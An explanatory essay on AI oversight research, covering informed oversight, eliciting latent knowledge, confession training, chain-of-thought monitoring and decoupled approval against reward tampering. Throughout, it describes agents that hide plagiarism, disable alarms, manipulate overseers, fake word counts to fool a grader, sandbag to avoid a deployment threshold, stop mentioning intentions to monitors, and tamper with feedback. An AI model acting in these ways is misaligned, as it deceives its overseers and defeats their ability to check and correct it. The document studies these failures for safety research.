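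An overseer who doesn't know what the agent knows can fail to recognize a good answer, even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. In an example from Arbital, an agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that fits some complete solution. The puzzle has many solutions, and the agent finds one and hands over a piece of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the overseer's solutions don't match this piece, so the overseer can't tell whether it belongs to a valid grid.

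Sometimes no realistic amount of extra intelligence would let an overseer work out what the agent knows. A one-way function, such as SHA-256, is easy to compute, but it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a given output. Suppose the agent's task is to choose an input that begins with 111 and compute the function's output. The agent can do this almost instantly, but an overseer who sees only the output can't tell whether the agent did the task or typed a random string.

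In both examples the overseer had everything needed to do the task, and the agent's advantage came from having produced the particular answer. To match it, Hugh would have to think about the specific action the agent picked, in much the same way the agent did, and more thinking overall would not be enough.

The agent could attach the completed Sudoku grid, and it has a reason to, because the grid supports its answer, but it has no such reason to mention an argument against its own proposal. The worst case in *Adequate oversight* is that the agent finds an argument t that Hugh's estimate of an action will be high even though the action is bad. Then E_A[R(a) | e, t] is high and E_A[U(a) | e, t] is low, but the agent's rule depends only on the first.

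Suppose there is a third box, C, in a handsome jeweller's case, and that Hugh and the agent both have the warehouse records. The agent cross-checks hundreds of entries and works out that C is an empty display model. Hugh has not made the connection and gives C an 80% chance of holding the diamond. He divides the remaining 20% between A and B in the old proportions, so A gets 14% and B gets 6%. The agent knows that C is empty and that A has a 70% chance, but it takes C because C has the highest rating.

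In 2014 Christiano had been less worried about an agent that is smarter than its overseer expects. He wrote on Arbital that if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, the only problem is that Arthur can't use all of its intelligence to make excellent plans, and people can fix that by trial and error. He is right about cases where the agent finds a good action that Hugh fails to appreciate, because the agent then settles for one Hugh likes better. But his argument doesn't cover box C, where the agent works out through its extra reasoning that the approved action is worthless and takes it anyway.

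How often this happens depends partly on how many actions the agent considers. If Hugh badly overrates one action in 10,000, an agent that considers ten actions has about a 0.1% chance of coming across such an action, while an agent that considers 100,000 is almost certain to. A later section covers agents that deliberately look for such errors.

### A stricter meaning of "better informed"

If sharing the evidence isn't enough, we need another way to define what it means for Hugh to know everything the agent knows. Christiano attempted a definition in a later post, *Towards formalizing universality*, which focuses on reasoners who draw different inferences from the same data.

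Christiano rejected defining "better informed" as Hugh having more accurate beliefs than the agent about every question, because nobody could meet that standard. Even learning something true moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. For example, when the 80% detector happens to point to the wrong box, Hugh's estimate for the right box falls from 0.70 to 0.37, although he now has more evidence.

Christiano's definition instead asks whom a third party would trust. Let E₁ be Hugh's expectations, E₂ the agent's and E those of an observer. Hugh's beliefs "dominate" the agent's, from the observer's point of view, if

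E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the observer hears about what Hugh and the agent think, the observer's best guess is still whatever they expect Hugh to say. Hugh fails this test on box C. An observer who hears that he gives it 80% and the agent gives it nothing, and who knows how thoroughly the agent has checked the records, will side with the agent.

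The test is demanding because much of what an agent knows may never be expressed as an argument. Christiano considers a procedure that searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels pictures accurately, then runs it on a new picture. The program may rely on a curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs. Its record is good evidence that it works, even if nobody has noticed the curve. Hugh therefore can't dismiss its conclusions as guesswork, and has to understand what they imply about the picture.

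The definition also depends on who the observer is. A company's engineers might trust their overseer over their AI system, while a user with different beliefs might not. Christiano hoped for a definition without this weakness, probably based on justified belief, but he saw no immediate way to find one. The subjective version was enough for his purposes, because someone who accepts that Hugh's beliefs dominate the agent's doesn't expect the agent to trick Hugh, though that person could be wrong.

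Hugh still needs a way to learn what Arthur knows. In 2014 Christiano suggested that Hugh might have enough time and resources to study Arthur's thoughts, or that several hypothetical copies of Hugh might pass messages to one another as those thoughts developed. He also suggested that Hugh could approve only of changes inside Arthur that someone could make understandable to him. All of these suggestions require a method for putting Arthur's reasoning into terms Hugh can follow. No such method existed, and in April 2016 Christiano made finding one a separate research problem.

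## The informed oversight problem and the attempts to solve it

The informed oversight problem is how to reward an agent accurately when it may know things about its own output that the overseer does not. Christiano's 2016 post sets it up as a game that an agent, A, and an overseer, B, play many times during training:

1. A receives an input x, which describes a task.
2. A produces an output y.
3. B looks at x and y and gives A a reward, B(x, y).
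4. The training procedure adjusts A so that its expected reward goes up.

U(y) denotes how good the output y really is by B's standards. B wants to set the rewards so that A earns the most by maximizing U(y). Christiano assumes that B is aligned, meaning it sincerely tries to reward good outputs, and that B is more capable than A. B can be a person with AI assistants, so the assumption does not require an unaided human to be more capable than A.

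If the overseer B is well-meaning and capable, the remaining danger is that B doesn't know something A knows. Training goes wrong if A can find outputs y₁ and y₂ such that A knows U(y₁) > U(y₂) but expects B(x, y₁) < B(x, y₂). This can't happen if B knows everything A knows and rates accordingly.

Christiano's example is an agent that has to create original art. Suppose A takes an existing painting, changes the colours and moves a few figures. Even if B is a far better judge of painting than A, B has to find the picture A started from to recognise the copy, and A knows which one it was only because it did the copying. B may even prefer the copy to A's original work, because A chose a good picture to copy.

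Christiano also outlined a toy model in which A and B can make only a limited number of queries to an oracle. Suppose the oracle is a catalogue of 1,000,000 paintings that shows one painting per query. A uses one query to fetch a painting to copy. B gets 1,000 queries, so by this measure it is a thousand times as strong as A, but if it looks up paintings at random, it has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one A copied. It would need 500,000 queries to have an even chance. If A told B the catalogue number, B could confirm the copying with a single query.

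Christiano thought that concrete approval-directed agents, which learn what is good from a real operator's scores, would probably fail if the informed oversight problem weren't solved. In a later note, he said that by the end of 2016 it no longer seemed to him the most serious problem.

### Looking inside the agent

The most direct remedy is to let B see how A produced its output. If B watches A fetch painting 482,113 and repaint the sky, B no longer has to search for the original. According to Arbital, B could then use all of A's information, but only if B understands something about how A's mind is organised. A solution that worked for almost any kind of agent would be better.

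In a neural network, the record of a computation is a very long list of numbers, none of which is labeled "copied". Taylor and colleagues surveyed the methods available in 2016 for making such systems easier to inspect. One method approximates the network near a single decision with a simple formula, so that a person can see which features of the input mattered most. Taylor and colleagues thought more transparent systems would be a good first step, but the existing work did not deal with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors or get around their checks.

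Training can also make the inspection less effective. If B lowers the reward whenever it recognises copying in the record, A earns more by copying in a way that B doesn't recognise.

Developers could instead train a separate system, an explainer, to tell B what it should know about A's output. An explainer that sees only the finished painting has to search the catalogue just as B does. To do better, it needs the information A has, so it must either read A's computation, which is as hard for the explainer as for B, or be part of A.

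### Rewarding A for explaining itself

Suppose, then, that A produces both a painting and an explanation of it. B reads the explanation before rating the painting, and also scores how much the explanation told it that it didn't already know. Call that second score Info. A trains to maximise

B + λ · Info

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the information counts. Say that A has three options. It can paint something original, which leaves little to explain. It can copy and keep quiet, or it can copy and name its source, in which case B learns a great deal and marks the painting down.

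| Option | B | Info | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.7 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Hidden copying | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disclosed copying | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Original work beats hidden copying only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.9, so λ must be above 1. It beats disclosed copying only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.2 + λ, so λ must be below 2/3. No value of λ satisfies both conditions. A does best by hiding the copying when λ is below 0.7 and by disclosing it when λ is above 0.7.

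With other ratings, a suitable λ can exist. An agent that hid its copying nine times in ten and disclosed it once would average 0.83 from B and 0.1 for Info. Original work also gets 0.1 for Info, so if B rates it above 0.83, some λ makes original work score highest. At a rating of 0.85, any λ between 0.5 and about 0.72 would work. But to choose λ, B would need to know how highly it rates hidden copies, which it can't identify.

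A comment on Arbital raises a broader objection. If the agent that picks the action also earns a reward for disclosing information, it will pick actions that give it more to disclose. It would prefer a painting spliced together from ten plagiarized pictures to an original landscape, because it would have ten sources to disclose.

### Separate objectives for the action and the explanation

The trouble comes from adding the two scores, so Christiano considered keeping them separate. One part of the system would choose the painting and train only on B's rating, while another would write the explanation and train only on Info.

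Suppose the first part submits a disguised copy. The explainer gets 1 for naming the source and 0 for not naming it, and it loses nothing when the rating falls, so it names the source. B then rates the painting 0.2. The first part learns that copies earn 0.2 and originals earn 0.8, so it starts painting originals.

This works as long as the explainer can always explain. The part that chooses the paintings gains whenever an explanation fails, so training pushes it towards copies that the explainer can't account for or whose explanations B can't follow. The two parts also need the same knowledge, or the explainer is no better placed than an outside detective. Developers can ensure this by using one network for both jobs, but training it for one job may change how it does the other.

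Taylor and colleagues adopted much the same plan in their agenda. They wanted a system to produce an action a and a report r. The system would choose the action based on the rating it would get in light of the report, and would make the report as informative to the overseer about the action as possible, even when this prevents the action from getting a high rating. For a program that writes novels, r could list the books that the novel refers to or copies from.

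But a list of books only helps with plagiarism. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form of report would be open-ended enough to reveal an offence nobody had thought of. They also distinguished the problem from scalable oversight, by which they mean supervising well when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight stays difficult even when feedback is cheap, because the system may be complex and deceptive.

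Some outputs are also harder to explain than others. The comment on Arbital separates cases where the agent can prove that its answer is good, as with the Sudoku grid, from cases where the only short proof would show that it is bad. A copyist could prove the copying with one catalogue number, but an honest painter can't prove originality, because no short document shows that a picture resembles none of the million in the catalogue. B can therefore trust a painting that comes without a confession only if it can count on A to confess to copying. The question in the comment is how to elicit these negative arguments.

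### Overseers that remember, and heavier penalties

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders suggested letting B learn from one round to the next. B now rates each painting before reading its explanation, but remembers all the earlier explanations. Info counts only what B could not have worked out from what it already knew.

With λ = 1 and the ratings from the table, A earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 the first time it copies a painting and explains how. That is more than original work earns, so A reveals the trick. The next time A tries it, B recognises the copy and rates it 0.2, and the explanation contains nothing new, so original work earns more. A also has no reason to save the trick for later, because each painting is a separate episode and A is trained only to do well in the current one.

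This works only if the explanations generalise. If A reports only that it copied painting 482,113, B is still defenceless against copies of the other 999,999. But if A reports that it mirrors a picture and then recolours it, B can check future paintings for mirrored originals.

Saunders listed several weaknesses. Each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which gives the learner very little to learn from. There may also be a period when A can carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well, so the agent is misaligned and nobody can detect it. The scheme doesn't help against deceptions that have no general explanation. A also receives the full reward the first time it uses each trick. That may be acceptable for paintings, but not for an action that does lasting damage on the first attempt.

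In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders also tried raising the penalty. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it must be. If B detects a forbidden action with probability p, it should impose a penalty inversely proportional to p. In the catalogue example, B finds the source of a copy 0.1% of the time, so it might set the reward for a detected copy at −1/0.001 = −1,000. Hidden copying then has an expected reward of 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about −0.10, while original work still earns 0.8.

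A penalty of 1,000 leaves almost no room for false alarms. If B wrongly accuses one original painting in 1,000, A's average reward for original work is 0.999 × 0.8 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about −0.20, and A does better by copying. A is also penalised only about once in 1,000 copies, so it could practise copying for a long time before its first penalty. If B has no chance of detecting an offence, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

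### Why not reject whatever the overseer can't follow?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, told Christiano in an online discussion that he had never really understood the motivation for the problem, because he wasn't sure why an AI should need to make original art. Christiano offered a case with higher stakes. Someone wants an AI system to protect a computer network and gives it a high reward whenever no attack seems to have taken place. The system searches for actions that will convince its owner there was no attack, such as disabling the alarms. The owner could see every bit that crosses the network and still not recognise what the system had done.

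Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but the developers could strengthen the overseer later with the agent's help. The 2014 essay gave him good grounds for reading the proposal this way, because in it Hugh approves of an action only if he can anticipate the good consequences himself.

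Christiano replied that this would be safe but might give up too much. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought such actions might be important to how people behave intelligently. An overseer who insists on knowing the reasons will not approve such an action until it is strong enough to see why the action works, and by then more capable agents will have found others that are even harder to explain. Developers who reward results would not have this limitation.

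He also doubted that anyone could apply the rule. It assumes that some actions are fully understood and others are not, but any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't.

Dai suggested that the overseer could approve of an action because it had visibly worked in the past. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, because the agent may know that the action only appeared to work. Dai pointed out that people run the same risk in their own decisions. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try several defences, find one that happens to stop the detector from going off, and use it from then on. Christiano had argued that people normally understand why their sophisticated decisions work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. But he accepted that reasoning from past success is too useful to leave out, and that it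 exposes even an agent trained without hindsight to the same risk.

Dai and Christiano disagreed mainly about how much useful behaviour lies beyond what an overseer can understand. If little does, Dai's strict overseer loses little and the informed oversight problem is much less urgent. Systems that learn by trial and error from enormous amounts of data make Christiano's side more plausible, since nobody can retrace everything they learned.

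Dai also proposed that the agent give the overseer its rationale as a hint. Christiano saw two difficulties. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, which might have to come from a rival system arguing against the action. The agent may also have learned something from complicated patterns in its training data that no hint would reveal.

In another discussion, Dai wondered whether informed oversight amounted to reverse engineering the whole model, which would take too much work to compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano answered that the overseer has to know only what the model knows, which is less than understanding everything it does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. It probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is far easier than designing the formula by hand. The example is a favourable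 one, however, because the finished formula is much easier to read than a network with billions of parameters.

### From informed oversight to eliciting latent knowledge

The second difficulty with hints became a research problem of its own. In the 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how developers could get a model that predicts camera footage to reveal things it knows that the footage does not show.

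The starting point is to train a reporter, another network that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. In the main example, the cameras monitor a diamond in a vault, so an obvious question is whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

At least two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One, the direct translator, answers according to the information in the prediction model. The other, the human simulator, answers with whatever a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree whenever the person is right. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. No training example favours the first answer,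 because people label only the cases they understand.

The explainer from 2016 has the same weakness. Its reward depends on how informative B judges the explanation to be, so it could learn to offer whatever B finds informative. The 2021 version also drops the assumption that the overseer is more capable than the model, since the people asking the questions may be much less capable.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu tested each proposed remedy by looking for any conceivable case in which it would fail. One proposal was to penalise reporters that are complicated or slow, in the hope that simulating a person takes more work than reading out a fact. But if the model represents the world in a very unhuman way, translating that representation into human terms could take more work than the simulation. They found no strategy that survived every case they could think of. The test is demanding, and a method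 that fails it might still work on the networks people actually build.

### Confessions with a reward of their own

The idea of separate objectives reappeared in training experiments at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, to produce a second output called a confession. After answering a user, the model receives a system message prompting it to report on its answer. The model lists the instructions and objectives that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

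The reward for the answer depends on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and more. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. The confession never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward it got for its answer and get more for admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. If that is a share of all answers, the proportion of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 8.8% if the model did so in half of its answers, and about 44% if it did so in a tenth. The researchers could also count only the violations they could identify themselves, so the figure is weaker evidence about facts that an overseer cannot check.

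Another experiment comes closer to the conditions of the informed oversight problem, because the judge was too weak to assess the model's work reliably. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put a number such as "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed.

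Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing the chances of success. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might again fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can support a true confession by showing how it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. This works even if the judge is easy to fool, as long as a true confession is more likely to convince it than a false one. The copied painting would meet this condition, because the source is easy to check once A names it.

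Using the same model for the answer and the confession also deals with the main weakness of a separate explainer. Barak and colleagues note that the confessing model has access to the internal activity that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They had not yet tested how much this access helps.

Most of the failures came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. These failures are the least worrying by the standard of informed approval, because the model had no knowledge to withhold. A test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, produced a harder case. The model knew that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In many of the cases counted as failures to confess, it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so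 to stay under the threshold, a motive that an overseer would badly want to know.

In Christiano's version, B reads the explanation before rating the output, so the model gains nothing from copying if it discloses the copying. OpenAI's method rewards the confession separately. The copied painting would keep its score of 0.9, so the model has no new reason to paint something original. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

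OpenAI could let the confession lower the reward for the answer. A single network trained on the total reward would then face the same choice as the agent that maximised B + λ · Info, and might get more reward by withholding information. Developers could still apply each reward only to the part of the output it concerns, as Christiano's two objectives require, but the same network would produce both parts. OpenAI's rule avoids this risk but leaves the rating of the answer as uninformed as before.

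Barak and colleagues point out another limit, similar to the question Taylor and colleagues left open about the form of a report. A confession follows a fixed structure, so a model may answer the questions honestly and still omit something nobody thought to ask about. They expect the model's own reasoning to be a better source of such surprises.

### Whether the grader should read the reasoning

That reasoning is the chain of thought, the text that a model such as GPT-5 Thinking writes while it works towards an answer. In the word-count task, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. A judge who read this would have known to distrust the numbers in brackets. Informed approval therefore seems to require showing the chain of thought to the grader, which is usually another language model that scores each attempt during training.

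OpenAI's policy is to avoid basing rewards on the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Suppose a grader gives an answer 0.2 when the reasoning includes a plan to fool the grader, but would give the same answer 0.9 if the model had left the plan out. The model can then raise its reward either by giving up the trick or by no longer mentioning it, and on a difficult task the second is likely to be easier. After enough training, the reasoning would look innocent, and the grader would know no more than if it had seen only the answer.

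Developers can still learn from a chain of thought that is hidden from the grader. They run a monitor, a separate system that reads the reasoning and looks for misbehaviour but does not affect the reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that states its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

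It has proved difficult to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning. OpenAI built a tool to look for violations and found that graders had seen the chain of thought in part of the training of several recent models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made a similar mistake that affected three of its models, exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

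OpenAI investigated whether its error had done any damage. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused, and estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals or had a similarly worrying effect.

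The review also describes how OpenAI's measurements could miss such an effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. That would be 15 per million training attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The average scores would hardly change, but in a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without knowing the size of the run, which is commercially sensitive.

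The reviewer noted that rewards sometimes change how a model writes its chain of thought even when the grader sees only the answers, and that new models may pick up uninformative reasoning when they train on older models' outputs. The reviewer thought that either effect might matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. OpenAI's own measurements are more reassuring about the first effect, since reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models did not appear to reduce monitorability much.

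Developers can use what the monitor finds without punishing the model for writing it down. Once they learn that a model is inventing word counts, they can replace the judge with a short program that counts words. The improved grader still sees only the answer, so the model gains nothing by leaving the trick out of its reasoning. This resembles the approach of Saunders's overseer, who uses each explanation to judge later actions better. It has the same drawback, because the trick keeps earning rewards until somebody reads about it and finds a fix.

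In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. A monitor's failure to find anything wrong would be natural evidence to include. But if developers keep changing the training until the monitor stops flagging problems, they put some pressure on the model's reasoning, and may end up choosing a model that has stopped writing down its intentions rather than one that has stopped cheating.

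## Approval won by misleading the overseer

An overseer can think about a proposal for a week, know everything relevant that the agent knows, and still approve a bad action because the agent picked a proposal that misleads him. Christiano calls the condition that rules this out "soundness". On Arbital he describes it as the hope that an agent cannot learn to undermine the evaluation, for example by finding actions that survive every criticism but achieve nothing.

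Suppose Arthur proposes a meal-kit subscription that would double the family's food bill. Hugh has all the facts, including the prices, recipes and cancellation terms, and a free week to think. Of the thousands of ways to word the proposal, Arthur chooses one that begins with how tired Hugh looked on Thursday and gives the cost as "less than a coffee per meal". This may sway Hugh even if he knows Arthur chose the wording because it works on him, just as people who understand advertising still fall for it. Extra time may not help if he spends it rereading the proposal. Rewarding the explanation separately from the action, as in the last section, doesn't help either if the explanation is what sways him.

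### The highest-rated action

Christiano addresses this worry in *In defense of maximization*. He imagines a system that takes whichever action its overseer would approve of most, and admits that the word "most" can be unsettling. People use approval as a proxy for good consequences, and the two are especially likely to differ at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands so badly that he expects impossibly good results. The most persuasive argument might be the one that best exploits human weaknesses. In a more extreme case, merely viewing the proposal would compromise the overseer's computer and let the system set its own ratings.

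Ordinary errors in the ratings do much less harm. Suppose Hugh's rating R(a) never differs from U(a), the action's real value, by more than δ. If a* is the action he rates highest and b is the action that is really best, then

U(a*) ≥ R(a*) − δ ≥ R(b) − δ ≥ U(b) − 2δ

With δ = 0.05, Arthur's choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best one available. But this guarantee holds only if Hugh's error stays within δ for every action Arthur might find. Suppose Hugh rates 100,000 proposals to within 0.05 of their true value and gives none of them more than 0.95, but would give a 1 to one more proposal that is worthless. His average error rises by only about 0.00001, yet Arthur picks the worthless proposal. If the developers checked 1,000 proposals at random, they would have about a 1% chance of noticing the problem.

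### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought this was probably not a fatal objection, partly because the overseer rates actions rather than consequences. Arthur will take a harmful shortcut only if it looks good to Hugh, as with the shopper that could open accounts in false names. Deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer remain possible, but Christiano considered them less troubling than loopholes in a goal, and apparently much easier to address. How much easier depends on what counts as an action, since Arthur has plenty of room to mislead Hugh in a three-page plan but hardly any in "Buy six eggs".

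The overseer can also get help from AI systems about as capable as the agent. These systems can point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or two agents can argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. This works if it is easier to expose a misleading argument than to construct one, which Christiano does not show. The assisting systems also learn from approval, so they may get more of it for a persuasive objection than for a true one.

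Some attacks would succeed before the overseer could consult anyone. To prevent these, Christiano suggested having slightly weaker AI systems look for problems in the rating process beforehand, so that people can fix them. The weaker systems may miss a flaw that the new agent is just capable enough to find. Increasing the agent's ability in small steps reduces this risk, but if an attack does permanent damage, the developers must catch every flaw that would allow one.

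Christiano's remaining reply was to organise the agent's reasoning so that it doesn't search for such attacks. He wrote that he had no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval seemed especially problematic, but that he would be more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

### Approval of each step in the reasoning

An agent that maximises approval chooses its final action a by the overseer's rating, R(a), but this leaves open how it chooses what to think about. In *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, Christiano describes two standards. The agent could make whatever internal decisions lead to the final action with the highest R(a). Alternatively, each internal decision i could have its own rating function, Rᵢ, and the agent would take the step that the overseer would rate highest in its own right.

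Suppose Arthur is about to write up the meal-kit proposal. It can spend another second comparing prices, or it can search its records for phrases that lower Hugh's guard. Hugh would rate the proposal at 0.8 after the price comparison and at 0.95 after the search for phrases. If Arthur judges each step by the final rating, it searches for the phrases. If it judges each step by how Hugh would rate that step, it compares prices, because Hugh would rate "look for phrases that lower my guard" close to 0. Christiano's example is a search for unknown software flaws that would let the agent gain maximal approval.

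To build such an agent, developers would have to divide its reasoning into steps that an overseer can understand, teach it to predict the ratings of those steps, and make it choose its steps based on these ratings. Ordinary training does not obviously do this. Gradient descent works backwards from the output's score, adjusting the network's weights in whatever direction would have raised that score. Christiano says this can be thought of as a rough way of estimating each Rᵢ from R. If the estimate is too rough, the system in effect judges its steps by the final rating. In the meal-kit example, training would reinforce the search for phrases because that search raised the score by 0.15.

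Rating the written reasoning of current language models would not be enough, because the ratings control the agent only if the steps the overseer sees actually produce the action.

In an online discussion of the 2014 essay, a commenter objected that each level of approval solves the problem for the level above but has the same problem itself. The reply was that trouble arises only if something goal-directed lies beneath the lowest approval-directed level. Christiano hoped to have only simple routines there, too weak to outwit the overseer. He was more concerned about whether sensible steps would add up to good behaviour overall, and he acknowledged that nobody had a theory relating the whole system's properties to those of its parts.

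### A protocol with a challenger

Christiano's most concrete design doesn't require any access to the agent's reasoning. It adds a second learner, the challenger, which can object to the agent's proposals. The procedure on Arbital works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system carries it out immediately.
2. Otherwise, the challenger examines the proposal. If it doesn't object, the system carries out the action and the challenger gets a score of 0.
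3. If the challenger objects, the overseer reviews the proposal and can call on any number of further agents for help. These agents follow the same procedure, except that all their proposals go to a challenger.
4. The overseer gives the agent +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and gives the challenger +1 or −1 depending on whether it was right to object.
5. The system drops the proposal and asks the agent for another action.

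Out of 10,000 proposals, the system would carry out about 9,900 without review and pass about 100 to the challenger. If the challenger objected to 10 of those, the overseer would score those 10. The agent makes each proposal before anyone knows whether it will be reviewed, so it can't behave well only when a review is coming. A harmful proposal still has at least a 99% chance of going ahead, so the protection comes almost entirely from what the agent learns.

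If p is the probability that the overseer will agree with an objection, the challenger's expected score for objecting is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

This is above 0 only when p is more than 1/2. So if the challenger sees that an action is bad but expects the overseer to side with the agent, it does better by not challenging the action. The further agents have to compensate for this by finding the faults in a proposal and helping the overseer weigh them. Christiano considered their involvement critical.

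Christiano hoped for three things from this design, which he called explicability, efficacy and soundness. Explicability means that AI systems can explain why they want to do something nearly as well as they can choose what to do, and that their explanations are rigorous enough for someone to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. Efficacy means that an overseer with AI assistants can evaluate a proposal as well as if she were as smart as they are. He accepted that explicability and soundness overlap, because training agents to explain themselves won't make them behave well if they can win approval by other means.

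Explicability and efficacy are easy to achieve when the overseer can watch an agent try something and score the result. If an agent claims it can repair a lamp, she can let it try and then switch the lamp on. She needs an explanation when she can't tell whether the agent has succeeded, when the results will take years, or when a trial would let the agent interfere with the evaluation. Christiano admitted that explicability is hard to achieve. It is much easier to train an agent to fly a drone well than to train one that can explain to a person why a particular motor adjustment was right. Efficacy is also difficult, because the overseer has to train her assistants with no outside check on her judgements.

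She can get some feedback on soundness by running the evaluation, seeing which attacks agents attempt, and fixing the weaknesses they exploit. If an agent deceives her, the challenger or another agent may be able to rebut it. But she can't recover in the same way if the agent threatens her, or attacks her computer so that it records her approval before she has consulted anyone. Christiano thought it was unclear how well the design would resist either kind of attack once the agents were much more intelligent than their users.

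Christiano had previously included a further safeguard he called a watchdog, a slightly less intelligent system that would filter anything from the agent or the challenger before the overseer read it. He withdrew the idea when he realised that the more capable systems might implicitly communicate with the filter. A filter too weak to devise a manipulative message could still pass one on, so its limitations guaranteed very little, and he thought the challenger might as well do the job. He remarked that the episode "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come."

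### Decoupled approval

An agent that is rated after it acts can also raise its rating by changing the overseer or the machinery that records the ratings. In an online discussion, Christiano described an action X that would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh would always rate 0.1 above X. Say Hugh would now give X 0.5 and Y 0.6. An agent rated after acting would get 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, so it chooses X. Arthur instead compares how Hugh would rate the two actions under the same conditions. Hugh rates Y higher whether or not he has raised his ratings, so Arthur chooses Y.

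*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of comparison into a training method. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the overseer to rate the second, called the query. Training uses only this rating.

Suppose the agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which she rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent gets ratings for the actions it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it instead gets ratings for separate queries and tampers half the time. Half of the ratings then include an extra 10, whichever action the query was about. On average, the agent receives 1 + 5 = 6 for queries about working and 0 + 5 = 5 for queries about tampering, so it learns to work.

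In general, if c is the amount that tampering adds to a rating and k is the query, the agent observes on average

R(k) + E[c]

The second term is the same for every query, so differences between the ratings are correct on average. In ordinary training, the overseer rates the action a that the agent has just taken, so the second term is E[c | a], which is higher for actions that tamper.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can corrupt it by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than a fixed amount. The table gives the results for the main task, where the agent also has to unlock a door to reach a large apple.

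| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging by the last row, about 6% of episodes count as tampering even when the agent gains nothing from it. Decoupled approval had the same rate. A second version, based on a different learning algorithm, tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% for its counterpart without decoupling. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from training on approval of single actions, because agents trained this way did not seek out chances to tamper. They mostly tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples.

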